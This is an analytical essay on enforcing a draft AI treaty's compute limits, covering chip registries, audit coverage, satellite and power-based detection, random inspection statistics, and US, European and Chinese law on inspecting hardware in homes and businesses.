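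The system is much worse at recording the end of a car's life. Scrapyards in the EU have to issue certificates of destruction, much as the draft treaty would require for chips, but the European Commission estimated in 2023 that about 3.5 million vehicles a year disappear from the records through unreported exports or illegal scrapping. Graphics cards would probably be harder to track than cars because they are small enough to throw away with household rubbish.

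Guns are a closer comparison, because their owners keep them indoors and seldom have to show them to anyone. In the United States, police can trace a gun from the manufacturer through the dealer to its first retail buyer, but federal law doesn't require a private seller to record a later sale to someone in the same state. In a 2017 study by Miller, Hepburn and Azrael, 22 percent of owners who had recently acquired a gun said they had done so without a background check, as did 50 percent of those who had bought privately. A chip registry that recorded only shop sales would also miss private resales.

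Registering every private gun can be expensive. Canada expected its registry of rifles and shotguns to cost taxpayers about C$2 million after fees. In 2002 the country's auditor general projected that the wider firearms programme would cost more than C$1 billion, and parliament abolished the rifle and shotgun registry in 2012.

New Zealand has tried a more gradual method that would suit chips better. Since June 2023, licensed gun owners have had to register their guns when they buy or sell one, and the rest have until 2028. A similar rule for data-centre chips could start with brokers, who handle many chips and already keep invoices, and make the seller responsible for a chip until the buyer confirms the transfer. An H100 is valuable enough to justify the trouble. Most people probably wouldn't bother for a used gaming card worth $300, even where the law let a government compel them.

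## How much hardware audits can find

Audit coverage is the share of relevant computing capacity that auditors can identify, locate and inspect. A single percentage can mislead, because an auditor may know who owns a chip without knowing where it is, or know where it is and have no right to go in. It is clearer to measure four shares separately:

| Share of capacity | What it lets an auditor do |
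|---|---|
| Owner known | Ask the owner for records |
| Location known | Find the building |
| Open to inspection | Enter the building |
| Inspected | Compare the chips with the records |

The first two shares overlap only partly, since a satellite image may reveal a data centre whose owner nobody has identified.

### What the public figures cover

Using Epoch AI's data, Koopmanschap and Barten's *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) reports that Epoch had assigned 15.7 million of 20.2 million AI chips, or 78 percent, to a known owner, but that the data centres it had identified held only 15 percent of the total. The paper calls these "chips", but the figures are almost certainly in H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts Google's holdings at about 5 million H100-equivalents, or a quarter of the world's total, which implies a total of about 20 million.

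The 15 percent figure is out of date. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* gave 44 percent across 86 sites in September 2026, and Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives 46 percent as of December 3, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 30 to 79 percent. Much of the rise probably comes from Epoch expanding its research. The database mostly leaves out data centres that opened before 2024, so it is a poor guide to where the older chips are.

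"Owner known" means only that Epoch has estimated how each chip maker's sales divide among the main buyers. These estimates can show roughly how many chips Microsoft has, but not who owns a particular H100. About 1.1 million of the remaining 4.5 million H100-equivalents belong to Chinese companies, which Epoch treats as a single group. The other 3.4 million belong to a mix of owners that, according to Epoch AI's *FAQ*, includes smaller cloud companies, government-backed projects, businesses and research laboratories. Epoch also counts rented chips as belonging to the cloud company, so a known owner may not be the user.

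Nobody publishes the other two shares. No treaty gives inspectors the right to enter AI data centres, so the share open to international inspection is essentially zero. Even a complete list of addresses doesn't guarantee visits. In the 1990s, US officials made only 27 percent of the computer checks the law required.

All these figures exclude gaming cards. On the middle estimate, consumers own 10.7 million H100-equivalents of these cards, and including them in the total would lower the share with a known owner from 78 to about 51 percent.

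### Three problems and a breaking point

Koopmanschap and Barten start from the principle that any group of chips large enough to break an agreement must be under control. They divide the task into three sub-problems:

- Preventing escape means stopping people from using chips in monitored buildings for banned work. Inspectors, cameras, and measurements of power and network traffic can all help. If they leave too much doubt, the authorities can cut the power.
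- Preventing uncontrolled acquisition means tracking every new chip from the factory to a monitored building. This is feasible because so few companies are involved. Only three make high-bandwidth memory, for example, and only ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines. As a last resort, governments could halt production.
- Detecting hidden capacity means finding existing chips that nobody has declared.

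For each part of enforcement, Koopmanschap and Barten look for an "enforcement breaking point", the threshold below which a policy stops working. They find no clear breaking point for monitoring known chips or tracking new ones, although both get more expensive as the threshold falls and more people can break the rules. They expect enforcement to fail first at detection. Yet when they sorted the measures in eight published proposals, they found that the proposals focus mostly on preventing escape.

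The paper also argues that if governments track all new chips, they need to search for hidden ones only once, when the agreement begins. This works for chips that go straight from a few factories to data centres, but shops sell gaming cards to unknown buyers every day, so inspectors would have to keep searching for those. Koopmanschap and Barten leave consumer GPUs out of their analysis, and their optimism about the first two sub-problems doesn't apply to these cards.

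### What is visible from outside

A data centre turns nearly all its electricity into heat, so satellite analysts look for cooling equipment, while power companies can look for unusual demand. Both signs fade as the site gets smaller:

| H100-equivalents | Power | Typical cooling equipment | Data centres of at least this size worldwide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | 335 to 1,325 |
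| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Somewhere between the other two rows |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary outdoor air-conditioning units | 10,000 to 30,000 |

The counts cover data centres of all kinds, and most of their capacity may have nothing to do with AI.

A building housing 10,000 H100-equivalents needs only about 2,000 square metres but has cooling equipment typical of a much larger one. In the United States, 43 percent of commercial buildings above 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3 percent of smaller ones, so a row of towers beside a small building stands out. With 1,000 H100-equivalents, the chillers look like those of a hospital or hotel. With 100, all the equipment fits into a 12-metre container, and its cooling units are of a kind found on 43 percent of American commercial buildings.

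Power records have a similar limit. Most commercial buildings use much less electricity at night, whereas a data centre's demand hardly changes. A power company can easily notice a constant demand of 10 megawatts, but smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines also have such demand. At 1 megawatt, the site could also be a large hospital or a cold store. At 100 kilowatts, it is one of millions of similar business customers in the United States alone. The records are still useful alongside images, because a building that looks ordinary may have an unusual pattern of demand. Inspectors would need the power company's cooperation, and privacy law may restrict what the company can share.

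Other methods add less. Aircraft can take more detailed pictures than satellites, but these pictures also show only the outside of a site, and the aircraft need permission to fly over it. Instruments that detect vibration or noise have to be near the site, so they can help confirm a suspicion but can't be used to search a country.

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that sites with 10,000 H100-equivalents are mostly detectable if nobody is trying to hide them, and that smaller sites are much harder to detect. They think deliberately hidden sites of even 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents can't be ruled out. They estimate that around a million H100-equivalents have no traceable owner, which gives a rough upper bound for the largest hidden cluster.

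The paper acknowledges that the 10,000 figure is based on a single study. In that study, a program that classified satellite images recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts. It missed all the smaller ones, but the study included only four, with capacities from 0.5 to 3.2 megawatts. A better program might find smaller sites, and intelligence agencies may already be able to.

Epoch AI warns that its database may be missing many sites below 100 megawatts, although satellites can supposedly detect sites as small as about 10 megawatts. An undated Epoch summary of 99 sites gives them a combined 20.4 gigawatts, or about 206 megawatts each on average, but Epoch looks for the biggest sites first, so this isn't a fair test of how small a site it could find. Epoch also notes that Amazon's standard data centres have no obvious cooling fans outside, although one can hold tens of thousands of AI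 chips.

Detection also depends on the type of chip. The conversion of 10,000 H100-equivalents into 10 megawatts assumes actual H100s. The same capacity in Nvidia's newer B200s would need only about 6 megawatts, below the level at which the program worked. Matching 10,000 H100s with gaming cards takes about 30,000 RTX 4090s, and those cards alone can draw 13.5 megawatts, nearly twice as much as the H100s alone. A very large collection of gaming cards should be easier to spot than H100s with the same TPP.

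Satellites could probably not find sites near the thresholds that people have proposed. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues sets the limit at 16 H100-equivalents. Koopmanschap and Barten list two other plans from 2025 that would require licences for sites above a set capacity: *A Narrow Path* from 10^17 FLOP/s, or about 100 H100s at 16-bit speeds, and Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* from 10^18 FLOP/s, or about 1,000 H100s.

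The number of possible sites rises as the threshold falls. A million H100-equivalents could fill 100 sites of 10,000 each, 10,000 sites of 100 each, or 62,500 sites at the treaty's limit of 16.

Workers at a site may report it even if nothing is visible from outside. Baker and colleagues count 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4 and 529 to Meta's Llama 3, so a secret project of that size would have many potential whistleblowers. Someone with 48 gaming cards might work alone, with no colleagues who could report the project.

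### Inspecting a random sample

If auditors can't visit everyone, they can visit a random sample. Suppose a fraction f of all holders breaks the rule, and an inspection always exposes a rule-breaker. The chance that n inspections find at least one is

P = 1 − (1 − f)^n

Each inspection has a probability of 1 − f of landing on an honest holder, and (1 − f)^n is the probability that all n of them do. Solving for n gives the number of inspections needed:

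n = ln(1 − P) ÷ ln(1 − f)

If 1 holder in 1,000 breaks the rule and the auditors want 95 percent confidence of finding one, they need

ln(0.05) ÷ ln(0.999) = 2,994.2, or 2,995 inspections

| Share of holders breaking the rule | Inspections for 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 29 |
| 1 in 100 | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 |

Sampling is attractive because the formula doesn't depend on the total number of holders. About 3,000 inspections are enough whether there are 100,000 holders or 10 million. But the formula is accurate only when the sample is a small part of the whole. If one of just 1,000 holders breaks the rule, auditors have to visit 950 to have a 95 percent chance of finding that holder.

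Audits can find some rule-breakers and still miss most of them. If 1 in 1,000 of 30,000 sites breaks the rules, there are 30 rule-breakers, and 3,000 inspections would catch three of them on average. This may be enough to deter companies that fear a fine, but not to rule out that any dangerous site remains.

If an inspection exposes a rule-breaker only half the time, the auditors need about 6,000 visits instead of 3,000. If 1 percent of inspections wrongly flag an honest holder, 3,000 visits produce about 30 false alarms alongside the three real cases. Baker and colleagues suggest asking for clarification first, and moving to a focused investigation and then to more intrusive checks only if doubts remain.

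Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposes inspecting a sample of chips rather than a sample of their owners. Firmware on each chip would occasionally take a snapshot of the part of the model in its memory and store a digital fingerprint of it. The owner would have to keep records showing which training run produced each snapshot. An inspector would check the chip's serial number, read the fingerprints and look for signs of tampering. Because a large training run uses many chips and each could hold evidence of it, inspectors would need to catch only one chip from a banned run.

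The number of inspections needed depends on the share of all chips that took part in the run. Shavit considers a world with 10 million AI chips, each three times as fast as an H100. To have a 90 percent chance of catching a run of about 10^25 FLOP within 30 days of its end, inspectors would have to check roughly 232,000 chips a year. At 1,000 chips per inspector, that would take about 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 active inspectors the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) had in 2021.

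The number of inspectors required rises tenfold each time the compute limit falls tenfold. To enforce the draft treaty's ban at 10^24 FLOP, the same method would need about 2,300 inspectors. At 10^22 FLOP, where the treaty starts to require approval, inspectors would have to check every chip in the world 23 times a year. Random chip checks therefore suit limits near the EU's threshold much better than those in the treaty.

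Shavit leaves out personal computers because policing what citizens do on them would be unacceptable. The method also wouldn't work on today's gaming cards, since they don't keep the log it needs. An inspector could confirm that a card was there, but would learn little from it about past training. Shavit also accepts that gaming cards and older, untracked chips limit how small a training run the system can reliably detect.

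### When the rule-breaker isn't on the list

Auditors draw random samples from a list of registered holders, so they cannot select anyone missing from it. If nine in ten rule-breakers are missing, auditors need about 30,000 inspections instead of 3,000 for the same confidence. If all of them are missing, auditors could inspect every registered holder, find nothing wrong and still know nothing about the unregistered holders, who include the people with the most to hide.

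Auditors can detect some missing chips by sampling from the manufacturer's list of serial numbers. Baker and colleagues propose random checks of chips' locations and owners, from manufacture to destruction. If 2 percent of a million chips are missing, a random sample of 149 has a 95 percent chance of including at least one of them. The auditors would then know that the chip is missing and who last had it, but not where it is.

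Treating missing chips as suspicious should work for new data-centre chips, because few honest owners would lose an H100. For gaming cards it would produce mostly false alarms, because many people sell them or throw them away without telling anyone. Baker and colleagues would consider exempting users with small quantities of AI chips, and they recognise that chips already sold would be a problem.

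### Too small to measure

Baker and colleagues point out that a threshold's size relative to the world's total AI computing power also matters. If the threshold is a tiny fraction of the total, a violation may be smaller than the margin of error in estimating that total. The real uncertainty is much larger than 1 percent, but even a 1 percent error in a total of 20.2 million H100-equivalents is 202,000, enough for more than 12,000 clusters at the treaty's limit of 16.

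Outside estimates are also imprecise for a single site. Epoch reckons its estimates of a data centre's computing-equipment power are within a factor of 1.4 about 80 percent of the time. A site that appears to have 100,000 H100-equivalents could easily have 75,000 or 130,000. If the owner declared 100,000, satellite images could not show whether a few thousand had gone missing. An inspector who reads serial numbers can do far better, but only in the buildings they enter.

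Baker and colleagues limit their proposals to thousands of AI chips partly because a much lower limit would also cover gaming cards. The best 100 gaming cards have the computing power of about 33 H100s, so verifying the use of tens of AI chips requires showing that nobody has secretly put together 100 gaming cards. Their argument shows that global accounting is a bad way to find small groups of chips, not that such groups are harmless.

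### How nuclear inspectors treat small amounts

Nuclear safeguards, the IAEA's checks that countries don't divert nuclear material to weapons, already have lighter rules for small quantities. Under the standard agreement, a country can ask to exempt up to one kilogram of plutonium and enriched uranium in total, with the uranium counted at less than its full weight. That limit is well below the eight kilograms of plutonium from which the IAEA considers that someone might make a bomb. Sites with slightly larger amounts get at most one routine inspection a year.

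Since the 1970s, countries with very little nuclear material have been able to sign a "small quantities protocol", which originally suspended most reporting and inspections. This left the IAEA with hardly any means of checking whether a country still qualified. In 2005 its board called the arrangement a weakness and changed the standard text. Countries that accept the new version have to report their nuclear material, and the IAEA can inspect them. A country that has a nuclear facility, or has decided to build one, no longer qualifies.

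An exemption for small groups of chips would need a similar safeguard. If auditors can never check an exempt holder, they can't tell whether the holder has 10 gaming cards or 500. But they don't need to visit everyone who claims the exemption. It may be enough to give them the right to ask questions, and to inspect when there is good evidence that a holder has more chips than the exemption allows.

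In other ways, nuclear inspectors have an easier job. The computation needed for a given AI capability may fall by two thirds every year, so an exempt quantity of chips that is safe today could be too generous in a few years. The amount of plutonium needed for a bomb doesn't fall that quickly. The IAEA also deals mainly with governments and licensed operators, whereas the public can buy consumer accelerators in shops.

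### Three ways to organise audits

A regulator could audit everyone above a low limit, audit large sites and sample the small ones, or exempt small holdings and monitor sales. To compare the workloads, suppose there are 1,000 sites with at least 10,000 H100-equivalents and another 19,000 with 100 to 9,999. Both numbers of sites are within the ranges that Koopmanschap and Barten cite for data centres of all kinds.

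| Design | Visits a year | Chance that a given small site gets a visit |
|---|---|---|
| Audit everyone above 100 H100-equivalents | 20,000 | 100% |
| Audit large sites and sample 3,000 small ones | 4,000 | 16% |
| Audit large sites, exempt small ones and watch sales | 1,000, plus any follow-up | Depends on suspicious sales |

Auditing every owner would in principle give the best coverage, but if two inspectors could handle 50 sites a year, it would take 800 of them, nearly three times as many as the IAEA had in 2021. The larger difficulty is compiling a list of sites to audit, because outside methods can't reliably find sites of 100 H100-equivalents. The auditors would therefore spend most of their time on owners who had declared their chips. With a limit of 16 H100-equivalents, they would also have to audit internet cafés and animation studios.

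Sampling the small sites needs a fifth as many visits. Auditors still visit every large site each year, and these sites probably hold most of the computing power, since Epoch estimates that five American companies own more than 70 percent of it. A small site has only a 16 percent chance of a visit in any one year, but this rises to about 58 percent over five years if the auditors draw a new sample each time. A business with a reputation to lose would probably take that risk seriously. The design depends on owners registering, so it works best for data-centre chips, which mostly belong to companies that keep inventories.

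Random inspection can't usefully cover individual gaming cards. Sampling 3,000 of 180 million cards would give each card a 1 in 60,000 chance of being inspected, which is too small to deter anyone, and most inspections would find cards being used for games. Of the three designs, only monitoring bulk sales seems proportionate for these cards. It would miss a patient buyer who makes many small purchases, and it doesn't cover cards people already own. Shavit would accept an exemption for individuals who buy data-centre chips as long as they account for a small fraction of the total. Individuals make up most of the gaming-card market, so the same exemption would leave most of that hardware outside the system.

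The best arrangement is probably full audits for large data centres, random checks of smaller ones, and sales monitoring for gaming cards. A regulator worried mainly about the most advanced models would lose little by leaving gaming cards out of audits. A regulator who thinks the computing power of 16 H100s is dangerous would be leaving out the hardware that matters, but audits wouldn't find most of it anyway.

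### Moving the chips to the inspectors

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would require owners to move every cluster above the limit into a monitored facility, a step called consolidation. A chip in such a facility has a known owner and location and is open to inspection, so consolidation would raise three of the four shares. It would also make violations easier to recognise. After the deadline, 17 H100s in an ordinary office would be a breach whatever they were being used for, so an inspector would only have to count them.

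The treaty starts with sites above 100,000 H100-equivalents and then moves to those above 10,000, which matches the detection evidence fairly well. Sites in the first group are hard to miss, and those in the second are mostly visible if nobody is hiding them. After these two stages, inspectors would be looking for sites that satellites can't reliably distinguish from other buildings.

From then on, the treaty would rely more on declarations, sales records, whistleblowers and intelligence agencies. It also provides for challenge inspections, in which inspectors visit a suspected site that its government hasn't declared. Owners of large data-centre chips would have good reason to cooperate, because the treaty lets them keep their property and use it remotely, while an undeclared cluster would be illegal and hard to sell. A private owner of 48 gaming cards would gain less by cooperating, because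 the cards are useful at home and easy to sell one at a time. The owner also may not know that the limit exists.

Governments could pause after the second stage to see how many smaller sites come forward before deciding whether to lower the threshold further. The delay would leave thousands of smaller clusters unmonitored for longer, which Scher and colleagues would consider dangerous. But if inspectors can't enforce a lower threshold, the people who move their chips would mostly be those who choose to comply.

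## Inspecting hardware in homes and private premises

No US law limits how many gaming cards a person can keep at home, but suppose Congress passes one with the draft treaty's limit of 16 H100s or their equivalent. An agency then learns from sales records that someone has bought 50 RTX 4090s, which together equal 16.7 H100s, and keeps them in a garage. The agency could try to enter the garage, demand records from shops and power companies, make the owner register the cards, or check the chips over the internet. American courts would probably treat these four powers very differently.

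Koopmanschap and Barten leave the law out of their study of enforcement, but warn that legal obstacles may stop inspectors before technical ones do. That seems likely for homes. No court has ruled on a search for AI chips, so any prediction about the garage case has to be inferred from rulings on housing codes, junkyards, hotels and cannabis.

### Entering the garage

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution bans unreasonable searches and allows warrants only on "probable cause". In *Camara v. Municipal Court* (1967), the US Supreme Court held that a San Francisco tenant had a right to insist on a warrant before letting housing inspectors into his home. An inspector on a routine annual visit had learned that the tenant was living in a ground-floor unit, which the building's permit apparently didn't allow. The tenant refused to let inspectors in without a warrant, and after three attempts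 the city prosecuted him. He could have been jailed for six months.

The Court also made this kind of warrant much easier to get than a criminal search warrant. Police looking for stolen goods need evidence that the goods are in a particular building. For a housing inspection, a judge can rely on general standards such as the type of building, the state of the area or the time since the last visit, and the inspector doesn't have to suspect the occupant of anything. The Court thought this reasonable because the public had long accepted housing inspections, problems such as faulty wiring can't be seen from the street, and the inspectors weren't looking for evidence of a crime.

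A chip agency would want a warrant of this kind because it could cover every garage in a street. The agency could argue that graphics cards, like faulty wiring, can't be seen from outside. But chip inspections have no history of public acceptance, and if owning 50 cards is a crime, the inspectors are looking for contraband. In *Camara*, the Court said that a warrant can't justify a sweeping search of a whole city for stolen or contraband goods. Congress could reduce this problem by requiring owners to move their cards instead of punishing possession. Even then, a judge would probably refuse a warrant for the whole street but grant one for this garage, because the sales records point to it.

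The Court did not rule out entry without a warrant in emergencies, such as those involving spoiled food or epidemics. This exception might cover officials who have good evidence that a dangerous training run is in progress. The number of accelerator cards would not be enough evidence, since the owner could just as well be using them to render films.

Businesses can insist on a warrant too. In 1975 a federal workplace-safety inspector tried to enter the back rooms of an Idaho plumbing and electrical firm that had come up in the agency's selection process, not through a complaint. In *Marshall v. Barlow's, Inc.* (1978), the U.S. Supreme Court held that the owner could refuse entry without a warrant, but that a judge could issue one if a neutral inspection plan had picked the firm. Random audits of small sites fit this ruling well, because the auditing agency can show the judge how it drew the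 sample. It can also get the warrant without telling the owner and arrive unannounced.

The next table applies these rulings to 50 cards in different places. All of its entries are inferences.

| Where the cards are | Who can let the inspector in | If they refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Garage of a house | The resident | Warrant, probably with evidence about this address |
| Rented office | The business, but not its landlord | Warrant; a neutral inspection plan is enough |
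| University server room | The university | Same as for the office |
| Student's bedroom on campus | The student | Same as for the house |

The university room is the easiest of these to inspect in practice. A university has an inventory and a legal department, and would rather show an inspector its machines than go to court. A freelance developer who rents out the cards in a garage as a business is harder to classify. The garage is both a workplace and part of a home, so a cautious agency would follow the rules for homes.

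### The exception for closely regulated businesses

Inspectors of some trades don't need a warrant. In 1982 police officers entered a Brooklyn junkyard, copied down the identification numbers of several vehicles and parts, and checked them against a police computer, which showed that some of the vehicles were stolen. In *New York v. Burger* (1987), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the inspection because people who run a closely regulated business can expect officials to visit. An inspector of AI chips would similarly check their identification numbers against a registry.

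The exception is narrow, though. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the U.S. Supreme Court said it had accepted only four industries as closely regulated: liquor, guns, mining and junkyards. It refused to add hotels, although they need licences and have to follow sanitary rules. Even in a closely regulated industry, the government needs a substantial reason for its rules, warrantless inspections have to be necessary to enforce them, and the law has to limit when and how inspectors use their power.

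Congress might add large AI data centres to the list of closely regulated industries by licensing them and explaining the danger. New York's junkyard rules were fairly new, but the Court accepted them partly because junkyards belonged to an older trade that the state had long regulated. Data centres have no such history. States can also limit inspections more strictly than the Supreme Court does. New York's courts rejected the exception under the state constitution in 1992, according to an editor's note to *Burger*.

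In *Donovan v. Dewey* (1981), a case about mine inspections, the U.S. Supreme Court contrasted commercial property with private homes, where a search generally requires a warrant. Even if Congress classified gaming cards as a closely regulated product, inspectors would generally still need a warrant to examine them in someone's house or garage.

### Sales records, electricity and heat

Asking other people about the cards is much easier than entering the garage. Los Angeles required hotels to keep details of their guests and show them to the police on demand, and a hotel owner who refused could go to jail. In *Patel* the Court struck down only the requirement to show the records on demand, because a hotel must have the chance to object before a neutral official or judge before the city can punish it for refusing. The Court left the duty to keep records in place and noted that officials can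 usually issue an administrative subpoena, typically a simple form, without probable cause.

A law could therefore make shops record bulk sales of gaming cards and let the agency subpoena the records. The buyer probably couldn't stop this, because under the "third-party doctrine" people generally lose Fourth Amendment protection for information they voluntarily give to a business. The Supreme Court declined to extend the doctrine to long-term phone location records in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), but a receipt for 50 graphics cards reveals far less about somebody's life. In practice, this power would be less useful for tracing used cards, because private sellers seldom keep records.

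Electricity records raise a harder legal question. At full load, the 50 cards in the garage draw 22.5 kilowatts, or about 16,200 kilowatt-hours a month. An average American home uses around 900, so the extra usage would be obvious on an ordinary monthly bill. In *United States v. McIntyre* (2011), a federal appeals court in the Midwest allowed police to get ordinary meter readings from a utility without a warrant.

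Another appeals court, the Seventh Circuit, took a stricter view of modern meters in *Naperville Smart Meter Awareness v. City of Naperville* (2018). Naperville, Illinois, runs its own power company, which replaced residents' meters with ones that record electricity use every 15 minutes. The judges held that collecting this data is a search, because it can show when people are at home, when they sleep and which appliances they use. They also doubted that the third-party doctrine applies, since people don't really choose to share data by having electricity at home.

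The city still won. The judges found the search reasonable because the utility collected the data to run the grid and had promised not to give it to police without a warrant or court order. They added that easier police access might change their conclusion. If a chip agency searched 15-minute readings for illegal clusters, the main reasons the programme was lawful would no longer apply. The agency would do better to request monthly totals and rely on *McIntyre*, although other courts don't have to follow that ruling.

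Searching electricity records for hidden chips would closely resemble how police in Sacramento looked for cannabis growers. According to EFF, a digital-rights group whose lawyers challenged the practice in court, the local utility and police searched residents' meter data for more than a decade. EFF's *First Amended Petition for Writ of Mandate and Complaint* (2022) alleged that police received details of every home in a zip code that used more than a set amount of power, without suspecting any particular home.

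In January 2026 a judge ordered the utility to stop giving police such data for whole zip codes without an ongoing investigation. The Sacramento County Superior Court's *Judgment Granting in Part and Denying in Part Peremptory Writ of Mandate* (2026) found that the utility had broken a state confidentiality law. Police made their requests at regular intervals, on a form the utility had drafted with the claim of an "ongoing investigation" already printed.

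The ruling gives privacy limited protection because it rests on a statute that lawmakers could change. The judge rejected the claim under California's constitution and all claims against the city and its police chief. A federal chip law could probably override the statute by requiring utilities to report unusually high consumption. The owner of the garage would then have to rely on the Fourth Amendment, on which appeals courts have taken different approaches.

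The agency might also try to detect the hardware's heat from outside. In 1991 a federal agent suspected Danny Kyllo of growing cannabis under strong lamps in Florence, Oregon, and agents pointed a thermal camera at his home from the street. The roof over the garage was unusually hot. In *Kyllo v. United States* (2001), the U.S. Supreme Court held that this was a search, because the camera wasn't in general public use and revealed details of the home that agents would otherwise have had to enter to learn. Fifty gaming cards would look much the same, and the agency would need a warrant to scan a home for them with a thermal camera.

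The warrant requirement for thermal imaging of a home could change, because it applies to devices that are not in general public use, and anyone can now buy a phone thermal camera for a few hundred dollars. The Seventh Circuit noted in 2018 that the Supreme Court had given little guidance on what counts as general public use. An inspector who hears the fans from the pavement doesn't need a warrant, since any passer-by could hear them.

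### Making the owner register

A duty to register the cards raises a problem under the Fifth Amendment privilege against self-incrimination. An older federal gun law required people to register certain weapons used mainly by criminals, such as sawn-off shotguns, so registering one often amounted to a confession. In *Haynes v. United States* (1968), the U.S. Supreme Court held that the privilege was a full defence to charges of failing to register such a weapon or possessing an unregistered one.

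A registry of all gaming cards probably wouldn't force people to incriminate themselves, because owning a card is legal and most owners have nothing illegal to report. But if the law bans home clusters above 16 H100-equivalents and then orders people to register them, owners have to report their own crime. The government could avoid this by opening the registry before the ban starts, during the 120 days the draft treaty allows for moving clusters. An owner who missed the deadline could refuse to register, but the government could still prosecute them for having the cluster if it had other evidence.

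Congress amended the gun law after *Haynes*. In *United States v. Freed* (1971), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the new version, which covers everyone who possesses such a weapon except the federal government. Past Paper Hero's study guide *United States v. Freed* explains that the person transferring the weapon, rather than the recipient, now registers it, and that the law limits how officials can use the information. A chip law could copy both changes by having the shop register each card and restricting how officials use the records. Companies wouldn't be protected, because only individuals have the privilege against self-incrimination.

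### Checking the chips remotely

The agency might not need to enter a garage to inspect graphics cards if each card could report its location or what it was computing. In *United States v. Karo* (1984), the Supreme Court held that police generally need a warrant to monitor a radio beeper inside a private home. Collecting compulsory reports from a card in a garage would probably count as a search too.

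Collecting a signal from the card might still be a reasonable search, like the meter readings in Naperville. The agency's case would be strongest if the signal revealed very little, such as only that a card was in the United States, and went to a technical body instead of the police. A signal that showed when the owner was using the card, or for what, would be much harder to defend. Agreeing to tracking at the checkout might count as consent, but the Seventh Circuit was not persuaded by consent to something people can't realistically refuse. Gaming cards are easier to do without than electricity, so a court could decide the consent question either way.

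### Europe and China

Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which binds 46 countries, protects private life and the home. A government can interfere only if a law allows it and the interference is necessary and proportionate. In *Niemietz v. Germany* (1992), the European Court of Human Rights extended this protection to a lawyer's office, although it said governments may have more leeway with business premises.

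*Halabi v. France* (2019) is the closest European parallel to *Camara*. French planning inspectors entered a home without the occupant's consent or a judge's approval, and the court found a violation. For businesses, a thorough review by a judge afterwards can sometimes make up for the lack of a warrant. But in *Italgomme Pneumatici and Others v. Italy* (2025), the court held that Italian law gave tax inspectors too much freedom over which business premises to inspect and what to examine there. An audit programme for small offices would need clearer rules on both.

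European and US law differ most on records held by companies. Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights has no third-party doctrine, so a person can object when the state obtains their personal data from a company. An agency that wanted a list of everyone who had bought several gaming cards would have to show that collecting this data was proportionate. In 2009 the Dutch senate refused to make smart meters compulsory after a study warned that doing so would probably violate Article 8.

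Chinese law makes entry easier, at least on paper. The constitution bans unlawful searches of homes, but the police can issue their own certificate to inspect a home without going to a judge. Under the 2023 counter-espionage law, state security officers can also examine people's electronic equipment with approval from a senior official of their own agency. The government would therefore have little legal trouble inspecting a garage in Shenzhen. Its treaty partners would worry more about whether it wanted to, because these laws don't give foreign inspectors the right to take part.

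### How treaty inspectors reach private sites

The Chemical Weapons Convention already has challenge inspections like those in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues. Any member can demand one at any place in another member's territory, including private property, and the convention's executive council can stop the inspection only by a three-quarters majority vote within 12 hours. The inspected government must let the team into the area within 108 hours of its arrival in the country.

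The convention also requires a government to give as much access as it can, taking into account its constitutional duties on property and searches. If it can't give full access, it must make every reasonable effort to answer the suspicion in another way. No member formally requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years, so nobody knows how well this would work in a private home.

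The United States set its own conditions for inspections in a 1998 act. Officials must first ask the owner, who can refuse for any reason. If the owner refuses a routine inspection, officials can get an administrative warrant, like the one in *Barlow's*. For a challenge inspection, which is meant to catch cheats, they must meet the stricter standard of a criminal search warrant, which requires probable cause. If China accused the owner of the garage on the basis of secret intelligence, an American judge might never see enough evidence to issue a warrant. The president can also refuse an inspection that might threaten national security.

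A treaty could not remove the need for a judge's approval, because the Supreme Court held in *Reid v. Covert* (1957) that international agreements can't override constitutional rights. The Court is also reluctant to read arms treaties as applying to household matters. In *Bond v. United States* (2014), it refused to apply the Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998 to a woman who had spread irritant chemicals on a rival's door handle, car and mailbox. Congress would therefore have to say very clearly that a chip law covered gaming cards kept at home.

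Nuclear inspectors have broader access in countries that have accepted the Additional Protocol, an extra agreement with the IAEA. They can normally visit declared places on 24 hours' notice, or two hours for another building on a site where they are already working. They can also ask to take environmental samples at places the government hasn't declared. If the government can't let them in, it must try to satisfy them at a nearby location or by other means. Checking nearby works for uranium because it can leave traces in dust and soil, but chips leave no such traces. For private sites, the US act that implements the protocol generally requires the owner's consent or an administrative warrant, which is a lower standard than the act on chemical weapons sets.

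### The privacy objection

People who accept that AI is dangerous can still object to home inspections, arguing that a limit near household scale can't work unless officials know what people keep at home. This claim holds for the draft treaty's limit, but not for the US limit for overseas data centres, which is far above what any household has.

They then argue that officials can learn this only by entering homes or by watching a great many of them from outside. That is partly wrong, since officials can trace a large order from a single shop to the buyer. But it is true for cards bought second-hand or collected over several years, which are the cards a careful rule-breaker would have.

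Arithmetic supports the claim that nearly everyone officials investigate will be innocent. Suppose that 1 in 100,000 of America's roughly 130 million households has an illegal cluster, and that a search of power records finds all 1,300 of them. If the search also flags 1 in 1,000 of the other households, because they heat a pool or charge several electric cars, it produces about 130,000 false alarms. About 99 percent of the flagged households would then be innocent.

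Inspections would also intrude on residents' privacy. A card's serial number reveals little, but an inspector has to walk through someone's home to read it, and electricity meter data can show when the family sleeps. Officials may later use what they collect for other purposes. Sacramento's utility gathered its data to supply and bill customers, and police used it to look for cannabis. If a list of homes with expensive graphics cards leaked, it could help burglars choose targets.

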